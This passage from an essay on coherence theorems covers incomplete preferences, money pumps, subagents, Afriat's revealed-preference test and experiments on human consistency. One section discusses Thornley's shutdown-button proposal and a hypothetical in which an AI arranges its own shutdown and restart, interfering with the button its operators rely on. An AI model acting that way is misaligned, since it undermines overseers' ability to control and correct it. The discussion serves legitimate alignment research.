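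Wentworth replied that he had mainly meant Ngo's essay, and that Shah did understand the problem of assumed probabilities. But he called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility, because this is true only for uninteresting choices of outcome. He thought many readers had concluded that the theorems hardly ever apply to real systems. Even a bacterium swimming for food has to use limited energy efficiently, so the theorems should yield predictions about it that might turn out to be false.

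Shah agreed about the bacterium. He accepted that the theorems have content once someone has said what is scarce for a particular system and what it can spend, and he said that they influence his own decisions. He was objecting to an argument that starts from only the premise that a machine is intelligent and concludes that it is dangerous. Wentworth said that the two of them basically agreed on this.

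## Agents that avoid dominated choices without maximising expected utility

Shah and Wentworth agreed that the theorems have content once someone has specified what a system can waste. In 2023 Elliott Thornley reviewed the results that people had cited as "coherence theorems". He argued that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies, as the term implies.

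The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey begin with axioms about preferences and don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but only for an agent that can already rank the results of its actions in every state.

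Thornley traced the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. On Thornley's reading, Omohundro overlooked completeness, so he assumed that an agent without circular preferences can rank all its options. But an agent can also avoid circular preferences by having no preference between many of its options.

### The egg and the album

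Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, like the person choosing between law and music who still had no preference after a small pay rise.

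No utility function can represent a gap. If we give the egg and the album equal utilities, and also give the album the same utility as the egg with a dollar, then

$$u(\text{egg})=u(\text{album})=u(\text{egg}+\$1)$$

Yet she certainly prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

A single forced choice doesn't show whether she was indifferent or had a gap in her preferences. An observer could repeat the test on saved copies of a program. If a dollar were added to the egg, an indifferent program would always take the egg, while one with a gap might still take the album on some runs. A program that makes mistakes might do the same.

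Economists have looked for incomplete preferences in records of what people chose. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that two options' ranges can overlap without either option being better. They show that even population-wide totals of choices can rule out the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences. This requires an instrumental variable, roughly a factor that affects choices but is unrelated to preferences. They apply their methods to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio.

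### A pump that doesn't force anyone

The usual argument for completeness is a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg minus a dollar A−. The owner of the egg can swap A for B, and then B for A−. She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so she may accept both swaps. She then has A−, though she prefers A and could have kept it.

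The pizza diner made each swap because he preferred the new topping, but the egg owner's preferences don't require her to accept either offer. Thornley therefore proposed that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, if she gives up the egg for the album, she must then keep the album, because A− is worse than the egg.

Thornley proved that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take X now, or turn X down and choose between Y and Z later. If Y and Z were both worse than X, it would foresee this and take X. So if it turns X down, at least one of them isn't worse than X.

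The rule could cause trouble only if, say, Y is worse than X, so that the agent has to choose Z, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X, and we have already ruled out the case where both Y and Z are worse than X. The same reasoning works for longer series of choices.

The rule relies on the assumption that the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered. Suppose an agent turns down $40 for a gamble that usually pays $100, loses, and must now choose between $10 and $5. Both are worse than the $40 it turned down, so the rule forbids both. Commenters raised this kind of problem, and one compared the assumption to saying that he could always win at chess if he knew his opponent's moves. Thornley answered that if an agent ends up with a dominated result because it didn't know what was coming, the fault lies in its knowledge, not its preferences.

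In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) handles uncertainty by having the agent compare whole plans. A plan specifies what to do in every contingency, so the agent can compare "take the gamble, and take the $10 if it fails" with keeping the $40. The agent rejects any plan that is worse than another available plan. If several acceptable plans remain later, it also rejects those that were worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. The egg owner may keep the egg or finish with the album, but may not finish with A−.

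Petersen distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. This is easy to achieve under certainty, where even an agent that never looks ahead is unexploitable if no cycle in its preferences contains a strict preference. An agent is opportunistic if it also never happens to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Petersen proves that agents who choose plans in this way are opportunistic, and that this holds under uncertainty too if their preferences stay stable over time.

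### What critics of Thornley said

Several commenters objected more to Thornley's wording than to his logic. They said the theorems he listed are plainly about coherence, and that a coherence theorem need only show that avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour brings some kind of consistency. Thornley replied that people may use the label however they like. On the looser definition, coherence theorems exist, but they don't show that a capable agent must maximise expected utility.

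Shah offered a small theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any situation to any other, which is negative if someone would have to pay it to move. If it would pay $3 to move from the first situation to the second and $2 to move from the second to the third, it must demand at least $5 to go back to the first. Otherwise someone could profit by leading it round in a circle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circles. Shah agreed, and noted that the theorem also assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. He still objected that nobody can list every assumption when describing a theorem in ordinary English.

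Another critic asked for an example of a powerful agent that is neither Bayesian nor dominated, and said that one could also exempt a rock from Wald's theorem by saying it has no preferences. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. As an example, he gave an agent, however powerful, that prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between each of them and B.

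Some readers doubted that an observer could detect the gap. They argued that an agent that remembers what it turned down and acts accordingly will look as if it values the options it first hesitated between equally. A second choice can distinguish an agent with a gap from an indifferent one. Suppose an agent chooses among the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album, and takes either of the last two. An observer could record it as indifferent between those two and would then predict that it will always take the album with a dollar over the egg with a dollar, but an agent with a gap may take either.

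Johan Gustafsson defended money-pump arguments for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Thornley raised two difficulties with using the book to predict AI. Gustafsson argues that the axioms are requirements of rationality, which doesn't settle how a machine will behave. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences. As one reader understood the argument for completeness, Gustafsson relies on a principle of caution, that an agent should avoid situations that offer nothing better than what it has and in which it might choose something worse. The reader replied that the owner of the egg could enter such a situation and not choose the worse option.

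The case for continuity is weak even for agents without gaps. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the argument for it doesn't show that agents who violate it face a guaranteed loss. An AI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, and would still pay it if the risk were one in a billion. The AI gets something it wants in return, even though many people would find the payment excessive.

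### Committees, markets and bookmakers

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) described efficient systems without a utility function four years before Thornley's argument. Its example is an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese and likes a pizza with both toppings best. The agent won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. An indifferent agent would make either swap if it were free, but this one prefers to keep whatever it has.

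We can describe the agent as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushroom. They agree to add a topping, but one of them vetoes any swap of one topping for the other. Wentworth calls the members subagents, meaning agents that together make up a larger one. He showed that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences are not circular.

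*Why Subagents?* left uncertainty as an open problem, but a related result already existed for preferences at a single moment. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Nau removed completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and found that a set of expected utilities, instead of a single one, then represents the agent's preferences. Members of the set can value a prize differently in different states, like the husband whose wife was ill. At least one member must use the same utility function in every state, but Nau needed a stronger axiom to guarantee this for every member.

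The committee also helps to describe choices that depend on history. Wentworth's traveller prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. His preferences become consistent once we distinguish two ways of being in New York. The same kind of redescription made Maurice's preferences consistent, but here a fact inside the system may justify it.

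Such a fact can arise in a market. Suppose Ann values an apple at 2 and an orange at 1, while Ben values an apple at 1 and an orange at 2. Ann owns five apples and Ben owns five oranges. They also share a crate of five apples and five oranges. A sensible split gives Ann the apples and Ben the oranges, so each gets a share they value at 10. But Ann is 80% sure that it will rain tomorrow and Ben is 80% sure that it won't, so they bet the whole crate on the weather. The crate is worth 15 to either of them, so each expects 0.8 × 15 = 12 from the bet.

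| | Ann owns | Ben owns | Market's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After rain | 10 apples, 5 oranges | 5 oranges | 10 apples, 10 oranges |
| After a dry day | 5 apples | 5 apples, 10 oranges | 10 apples, 10 oranges |

Now an outsider offers to exchange apples and oranges one for one, in either direction. After rain, Ann trades oranges for apples. After a dry day, Ben trades apples for oranges. Nobody wants the reverse trade in either case. The market starts with the same total both times but trades in opposite directions. If it had a utility function over totals, 11 apples and 9 oranges would have to be better than 10 of each after rain, but no better after a dry day.

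Ann and Ben each maximise expected utility, and in neither case could they rearrange what they own to make one better off without hurting the other. An observer who sees only the totals would miss this. If he knew who owned what, he could describe the market's choices consistently, but its preferences would still be incomplete. The market does not rank Ann's owning the crate against Ben's owning it, because whoever has it would veto giving it away. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning that no single maximiser would behave as the whole market does.

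Wentworth gave another exception in his review of Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A bookmaker with a private source of information may change his odds for no reason anyone else can see. Suppose he prices a $1 ticket on a horse at $0.60 in the morning. At noon a stable hand tells him how the horse looks, and he changes the price to $0.80 or $0.40. Someone who sold him a ticket in the morning and bought it back at $0.40 would make $0.20, which looks like a successful money pump. But if the two prices are equally likely, the noon price averages $0.60, so nobody without the information can expect to profit from the change.

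The bookmaker is an exception only for an observer whose list of states leaves out the stable hand's message. If the list includes the message, the bookmaker can be an ordinary Bayesian who updates on what he hears. An observer who can't see the message could still check the odds over many races, because horses priced at $0.40 should win about 40% of the time.

### Whether the gaps would close

In 2023 Wentworth changed his mind about committees. With David Lorell, he argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps can do better by filling them in. Their example is a shared pizza, with these utilities:

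| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David can each veto any trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they finish with mushroom a quarter of the time, pepperoni a quarter of the time and anchovy half the time. If they give up their vetoes, they finish with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Giving them up raises John's expected utility from 1.75 to 2 and David's from 2.25 to 2.5.

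The bargain makes David worse off if three quarters of the offers are for pepperoni. He loses too much of his chance of anchovy, and his expected utility falls from 2.375 to 2.25. They can fix this by drawing lots beforehand, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third. They then finish with anchovy half the time, as they would without the agreement, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time, so each gains 0.125 in expected utility.

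Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can make this kind of improvement whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. The egg, the egg minus a dollar and the album are an example. An agent that keeps making these improvements will eventually have no such gaps left in its preferences, and a utility function can then represent it. Wentworth and Lorell offer the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely, and it assumes that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

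The argument is also harder to apply to an agent that isn't a committee. John and David each have utilities, so each can calculate what he gains. The owner of the egg needs some other reason to think that a better mix of chances is better for her. Stochastic dominance, which requires an agent to prefer gambles with better chances, may provide one. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses this rule for agents like her.

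A coin toss shows what such a rule can require. Suppose one ticket gives her the egg and a dollar on heads, and the album and a dollar on tails, while another gives her the album on heads and the egg on tails. If only the chances matter, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the first ticket is better, because it offers the same two prizes at the same odds with a dollar added to each. But if she compares the tickets state by state, she has no preference between them on either heads or tails. Someone who starts from states can therefore resist the conclusion that the first ticket is better, even though it seems obvious when the tickets are treated as lotteries.

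Petersen denies that planning ahead removes the gaps in an agent's preferences. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it preferred hay, because it could just as well have walked towards the water. Petersen proves that even if the mule hadn't foreseen all its choices, it would never come to act as if its preferences were complete over every set of options. If no new options appear, none of the gaps in its preferences close.

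Wentworth replied that such an agent makes all its trade-offs at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. The disagreement matters to them because Thornley hopes to use preference gaps to build an AI that doesn't resist shutdown, an idea he was still developing in 2025. If the AI has a gap between futures in which someone presses its shutdown button and futures in which nobody does, it should be unwilling to give anything up to move from one kind to the other.

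Another critic described how planning could undermine this. Suppose the AI starts with A, can swap A for B, and can then swap B for A+. It prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B or between B and A+. Petersen's rule excludes keeping A because A+ is available. The AI will therefore always make the first swap, although it would have no reason to if the second weren't available. If B is a future in which it has been shut down, it might arrange to be shut down and restarted in better circumstances. Petersen answered that the AI may still stop at B, so the rule hasn't given it a preference for A+ over B. This is correct, but an agent that follows the rule would still sometimes interfere with the button, which is what its operators would want to know.

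Bales questions whether advanced AI will avoid exploitable preferences. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Presumably few people can exploit this, or voting has advantages that make up for it. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict an AI's behaviour, but he doesn't argue for this in detail.

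He also shows that an AI might have a reason not to remove circular preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor whose preferences aren't circular. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, even though the AI that designed it prefers C.

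## Resources and budgets: when consistency can be tested

The pizza diner lost a penny, the traveller lost his fares, and the owner of the egg stood to lose a dollar. These count as losses only because each of them would rather have kept the money. Wentworth proposed that an observer start by assuming, in the same way, that the agent wants more of some resource it can spend on many different ends, such as money, time or energy. The observer can then infer the agent's other preferences from what it spends. An agent that gives up a dollar to move from X to Y prefers Y to X. If it could have reached the same result while spending less, however the world turned out, it wasted the difference.

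The agent doesn't have to want the resource for its own sake. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator doesn't care about money, but any dollar he wastes could have helped save someone.

### Alice's fruit

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example in which the resource is fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades:

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
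| After trading 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After trading 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| After trading 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

She still has one orange, but three fewer apples. In the first trade she gave 4 apples for each orange, so an orange must be worth at least 4 apples to her. In the second she gave up an orange for 2 apples, so an orange can't be worth more than 2, and no fixed rate of exchange fits both trades.

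A changing rate can't make Alice's trades consistent, even if apples are worth more to her when she has run out of them. If she liked each new basket at least as much as the one before, she must like 5 apples and 1 orange at least as much as 8 apples and 1 orange, which is impossible if she wants more apples. The observer doesn't need to know how much she likes oranges.

The same reasoning applies to lives. Suppose the hospital administrator values children more than old people, and moves money in a way that saves 2 children but lets 8 old people die. Elsewhere he makes two decisions that each save 2 old people but let 1 child die. Together, the three decisions save no additional children and lose 4 old people. Yudkowsky claims more generally that if no set of relative values fits an agent's trades, some rearrangement of them would have left it with more of one thing and no less of any other.

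He adds that an agent may reject a large option only because it exceeds the budget. An administrator with $100 million has to turn down a $200 million programme that would save 100,000 lives, even though it costs only $2,000 per life and the administrator spends far more per life elsewhere. An observer who didn't know the budget would wrongly call the administrator inconsistent.

### The bacterium's energy

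Wentworth hoped to apply this approach to things that can't describe their own preferences, such as the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in search of food. He admitted that it isn't clear what its utility function and its model of the world are, and that some choices make it trivially true that the bacterium maximises expected utility. For example, any path it takes can be the best one if its utility depends on every turn it makes. But if its utility depends only on the sugar it finds and the energy it has left, we could refute the claim by finding that it regularly burns more energy than it needs to reach the same sugar. Wentworth thought such a failure would still be useful, because it would reveal something about bacteria or the pressures that shaped them, or point to a better theorem.

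Shah replied that the resource is an added assumption. The agent must have no preferences about how it uses the resource, and it must want other things that it can get with the resource. Someone who enjoys handing over pennies fails the first condition. Shah thought that at least one talk on AI had relied on this assumption without stating it, and that this had misled people, himself included, into believing that a few simple axioms implied danger.

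Wentworth agreed that the theorems don't provide the resource. He expected agents with a large effect on the world to want resources, since money and energy help with almost any goal, but he said this argument has difficult steps. He would prefer a theorem that derived resources instead of assuming them. He tentatively suggested that an agent makes decisions in many loosely connected settings, and that a resource is whatever connects them. For example, what someone pays for lunch affects what rent they can afford mainly through their bank balance.

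*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) assumes that an agent cares only about the final state of the world, instead of using money to test consistency. Suppose a program can move to any of three rooms each minute, and all that matters is where it is at noon. Its policy is to stay wherever it starts. Since it could have moved from any room to any other, this policy is best only for an agent that considers all three rooms equally good.

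The proof involves no trades or opponents, and a version of it holds for policies that are nearly optimal. But it assumes that nothing before noon has value. If the program can also gain value before noon, every policy is best under some set of values. The post concludes that coherence is about maximising utility "over some specific stuff".

The program could still be indifferent between the rooms, which was one of Ngo's objections. Adding a resource that the program wants to keep, such as money, rules this out. Suppose staying costs a penny and moving is free. The program pays to stay in the kitchen when it could move to the hall, and pays to stay in the hall when it could move to the kitchen. No values for the rooms fit both choices.

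### Afriat's theorem

Economists had already worked out an exact version of this test for shoppers. It uses a list of a shopper's purchases, with the prices and the bundle of goods she bought each time. The cost of bundle x at prices p is p·x. If she bought x when y cost no more, she must like x at least as much as y. If y cost less, she must like x more, because she could have bought y and spent the change on something extra.

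The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids these comparisons from forming a circle if any of them is strict. For two purchases, it requires that

$$p^1\cdot x^2\le p^1\cdot x^1\;\Rightarrow\; p^2\cdot x^1\ge p^2\cdot x^2$$

In words, if she could have afforded the second bundle when she bought the first, then the first bundle must have cost at least as much as the second at the time of the second purchase. With more than two purchases, the same rule applies to every chain of purchases that leads from one bundle to another.

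In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this axiom is an exact test. A continuous and increasing utility function can account for the purchases if and only if they contain no such circle (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

Suppose a shopper buys apples and oranges. At prices of 1 and 2 she buys one apple and two oranges, and at prices of 2 and 1 she buys two apples and one orange:

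| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | (1, 2) |
| Prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | (2, 1) |

Each time she spent 5 when the other bundle cost 4. On the first occasion she could also have bought (3, 1), which is better than (2, 1), so she must prefer (1, 2) to (2, 1). On the second she could have bought (1, 3), so she must prefer (2, 1) to (1, 2). No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both purchases. She could have spent 8 instead of 10 by buying each bundle on the other occasion.

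If she had swapped them, her purchases would have passed the test, and Afriat's method would give a utility function for them. The method looks for a number φ and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

$$\varphi^s\le \varphi^t+\lambda^t\,(p^t\cdot x^s-p^t\cdot x^t)$$

Here φ is the utility of what she bought and λ is the value of an extra dollar. After the swap, each purchase costs 4 and the other bundle would have cost 5, so φ = 0 and λ = 1 work for both. The resulting utility function is

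$$U(a,o)=\min(a+2o-4,\; 2a+o-4)$$

Each of her bundles has a utility of 0, and she could not have afforded a bundle with a higher one. With the original purchases, the inequalities would require each φ to be less than the other, which is impossible.

Afriat's theorem needs only weak assumptions about the shopper's tastes, but without them any purchases would count as consistent. She must prefer more to less, or at least prefer some small change to any bundle. Otherwise she could be indifferent between all bundles, and any purchase would fit her tastes. The same fruit must also count as the same outcome on both occasions. If we let her distinguish "two oranges when oranges are expensive" from "two oranges when they are cheap", the circle in her preferences disappears, just as Maurice's did. Her tastes must stay the same between purchases, and the observer must know what she could have afforded.

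Even then, the test can detect inconsistency only if the budgets cross. If a shopper's income rises while relative prices stay the same, each new budget contains all the earlier ones. As long as she spends all her income, nothing she buys can violate the axiom, so a long record of such purchases is no evidence that she is consistent.

The theorem also evaluates each purchase at the prices on that occasion. Suppose someone buys one of each fruit when both cost 1, and two of each when both cost 2. They spend 10 in total, but would have spent 8 by buying two of each at the lower prices and one of each at the higher prices. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, point out that these purchases satisfy the axiom. They think this is reasonable, because the second purchase might have been for a holiday feast.

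### What an efficiency of 0.8 means

Real shoppers rarely pass the test perfectly, so economists measure how badly they fail. Afriat's efficiency index does this by shrinking budgets. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count a shopper's purchase of x as evidence that she prefers it to y only if y cost no more than e times what she spent. The index is the highest e at which these preferences no longer form a circle.

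In the fruit example she spent 5 and the other bundle cost 4. Both strict comparisons hold when 4 < 5e, or e > 0.8. At e = 0.8 the other bundle costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so neither comparison is strict and the axiom allows both, which makes her index 0.8.

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that this doesn't mean the shopper wasted 20% of her income, although people often read it that way. In one of his examples, a consumer spends 1 on each of two purchases and has an index of 0.8. She could have bought the same two bundles for a total of 1.3 by buying each on the other occasion, which would have saved 35%. In the fruit example, a swap saves exactly 20%, but only because the two purchases are mirror images.

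Polisson and Quah give a more careful interpretation. If the index is 0.8, then for any increasing and continuous utility function the shopper might have, she could have done as well for about 20% less on at least one occasion. In the fruit example, if she likes (2, 1) at least as much as (1, 2), she overpaid on the first occasion, when (2, 1) cost 4 and she spent 5. If she likes it less, she overpaid on the second. There are also utility functions for which she never overpaid by more than about 20%. Echenique recommends this wording, which appeared in an earlier version of Polisson and Quah's note.

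The index therefore describes the shopper's worst lapse, under the most favourable account of her tastes. It doesn't show how often she was inconsistent.

### Rats with budgets and Dutch households

Afriat's theorem doesn't require the shopper to understand money. From the 1970s, the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and their colleagues gave rats a limited number of lever presses to divide between two levers, which delivered different foods or drinks. They changed a price by changing how much each press delivered. In some experiments they raised the price of one drink and gave the rat enough extra presses to get its old mixture. A consistent shopper can't respond by choosing more of that drink, because it could have had the new mixture before and chose the old one instead. The rats generally chose more of the other drink.

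This helps answer whether a rat that turns left likes cheese or likes turning left. If the rat moves between the levers as prices change, a fondness for one side can't fully explain its choices. But a rat that always pressed the left lever would pass Afriat's test perfectly.

The same problem arises when testing people. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts. A budget might allow 60 points in the first account, 100 in the second, or a mixture such as 30 and 50. The computer chose a new budget at random for each choice. At the end it picked one of the 25 rounds and one of the two accounts, with equal chances, and the subject received €0.25 for each point in that account.

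The average index was 0.881. In an earlier experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though its 50 rounds gave them more opportunities to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones.

People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier. In the main analysis of 517 households, an increase of one standard deviation in the score of the person who managed the household's finances was associated with about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Adjusting for income from two earlier years as well barely changed the result. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the test measures an ability that affects real decisions. The association doesn't prove that consistency makes people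 richer, but the scores probably reflect more than how people used a computer mouse.

A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices, however. A subject who put every point in the first account would have an index of 1, even if some rounds offered 100 points in the second account and only 60 in the first. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, the 100 points were clearly the better choice. Only 29 subjects almost always chose the same end of the line, but many made smaller mistakes of this kind.

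To detect them, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. The subject who took 60 points in the first account then also appears to have taken 60 in the second when 100 in the first was available, and these two choices form a circle. With the mirror images included, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

The extra test works because the experimenters told subjects the odds. A subject who suspected that the computer was more likely to pick the first account could put every point there and still maximise expected utility by her own probabilities.

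Echenique doubts that we can use the index to judge which of two people is more rational. He imagines two shoppers who each have two personalities. One personality spends 90% of the budget on the first good, and the other spends 90% on the second. The first shopper uses the same personality in nine periods out of ten, while the second switches every period. At the prices he chooses, both shoppers have an index of 0.8, although the first is consistent most of the time. He found at least 70 empirical papers that use the index, and he warns that economists often treat it as a direct measure of rationality. Choi and colleagues report that their main conclusions also hold with other measures of consistency.

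Changing tastes are a less plausible explanation for failing Afriat's test when a subject makes all 25 choices in one sitting. Choi and colleagues also didn't tell subjects which account had paid in earlier rounds, so a win or a loss couldn't change anyone's tastes or beliefs.

### Savage's theory in the market

Passing Afriat's test shows that some utility function over bundles fits a person's choices, but it doesn't show that the person maximises expected utility. In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) identified what else the choices must satisfy when the observer doesn't know the person's probabilities. They consider an investor who buys money that pays out only in particular states. For example, a unit of "rain money" pays $1 if it rains, and a unit of "dry money" pays $1 if it doesn't. The observer sees only the prices and how much of each the investor bought.

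One purchase cannot refute expected utility in this setting. If the investor values every dollar equally and her probabilities for rain and dry weather are proportional to the prices, every way of spending the whole budget has the same expected utility, so whatever she bought maximized it. When the odds are known, one purchase can refute expected utility. For example, if rain and dry weather are equally likely and rain money costs more, a risk-averse investor who values money equally in both states won't buy more rain money than dry-weather money.

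With unknown odds, it takes at least two purchases, as in this example of Echenique and Saito's:

| | Price of rain money | Price of dry money | Rain money bought | Dry money bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Second purchase | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

These purchases satisfy Afriat's axiom. The second bundle would have cost 8 on the first occasion, when the investor spent only 6, so her choices don't form a cycle. But if she is risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before, her choices don't fit expected utility.

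Suppose for simplicity that her utility function has no kinks. The first purchase leaves her with $2 whatever the weather, so an extra dollar is worth the same to her in either state. Since she pays twice as much for dry money, she must think dry weather is twice as likely, which gives rain a probability of one third. In the second purchase the prices are equal and she buys only rain money, which leaves her with $8 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. An extra dollar is then worth at least as much to her in dry weather as in rain, so she can prefer rain money only if she gives rain a probability of at least one half, and no single probability fits both purchases.

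The general argument eliminates the probabilities. When an investor buys some of each kind of money, the last dollar she spends on each must add the same expected utility. If μ is her probability for a state and λ is the value of that last dollar, then

$$\mu_s\,u'(x_s)=\lambda\,p_s$$

where u′ is the value of a little more money in that state. If we write this equation for both states and both purchases and divide, μ and λ cancel:

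$$\frac{u'(x^1_{\text{rain}})}{u'(x^2_{\text{rain}})}\cdot\frac{u'(x^2_{\text{dry}})}{u'(x^1_{\text{dry}})}=\frac{p^1_{\text{rain}}}{p^2_{\text{rain}}}\cdot\frac{p^2_{\text{dry}}}{p^1_{\text{dry}}}$$

If she has more rain money after the first purchase and more dry money after the second, risk aversion means neither fraction on the left can exceed 1. The product of the prices on the right therefore can't exceed 1, and the observer can check this without knowing what she believes. In the example she has more rain money after the second purchase, so the two purchases swap roles, and the product is 1 × 2 = 2.

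Echenique and Saito's theorem extends this to any finite number of states and purchases. The observer lists pairs of amounts in which the first is larger than the second. Each state must appear as often among the first amounts as among the second, and so must each purchase, so that the probabilities and the λs cancel. The purchases fit risk-averse expected utility if and only if, for every such list, the product of the first amounts' prices divided by the product of the second amounts' prices is at most 1. There are too many lists to check one by one, but an efficient algorithm can decide whether any list violates this condition.

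The investor in the table would fail the test even if the value of money could depend on the weather. The second time, she spent more and money paid out in dry weather was cheaper, yet she bought none of it. Nobody who adds up separate, risk-averse values for rain and dry weather would do that. Her purchases do fit an agent that thinks both states equally likely but combines the two amounts in some other way, so she may still have definite beliefs.

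Other failures of consistency appear only if we assume that money is worth the same in every state. Suppose an investor buys 3 units of rain money and 2 of dry money when rain money costs twice as much, and later buys 4 of rain and 5 of dry when dry money costs twice as much. If money is worth the same to her in both states, the first purchase implies that she thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second implies that she thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. Without that assumption, some utilities fit both purchases. An observer who made the assumption could call a man like Aumann's worried husband incoherent even though his beliefs were consistent.

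Her beliefs must also stay the same between purchases. If the investor in the table had heard a forecast of rain before her second purchase, each purchase could have been the best available. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows which states she distinguishes and that money is the only good in each of them. With only two states and two purchases, the theorem can't distinguish a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser from a cautious agent like Baccelli's, though more purchases sometimes make this possible.

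In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito applied tests of this kind to students in a laboratory and to a sample of the general population in the United States. Most people's choices fitted some utility function. When prices changed, people adjusted their purchases in the direction expected utility predicts, but too little to fit the theory, whatever probabilities they held. Allowing for cautious agents with several probabilities didn't explain their choices any better.

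## Whether capable agents become more coherent

Most of the people Echenique, Imai and Saito tested made choices that didn't fit expected utility, and they could go home without finding out. An agent that bears the consequences of its choices may have more reason to change. Grace argues that incoherent preferences create incentives to remove them, so agents that can respond to those incentives will tend to become more coherent and pursue goals more consistently. Researchers have since tried to measure coherence in language models, which will answer thousands of questions about their preferences. The results conflict, partly because the researchers mean different things by "coherence".

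### Three routes to coherence

Grace sets out three ways the losses described by a coherence theorem might lead to more coherent agents. First, an agent that notices it is giving away money for nothing may change its own preferences. Second, its makers may reform it, or a training process that rewards success may favour less wasteful versions. Third, coherent rivals may outcompete it. She works out only the first in detail and expects the others to be similar.

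However, an owner can have a reason to change an AI's preferences even when the AI has none. Suppose an AI will pay more for red balls on Tuesdays than on other days. If it really values a Tuesday ball more, its preferences are coherent and it has no reason to change them. But suppose its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The two of them together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to change the AI. The change would remove a disagreement between him and the AI, rather than an inconsistency in the AI's own preferences.

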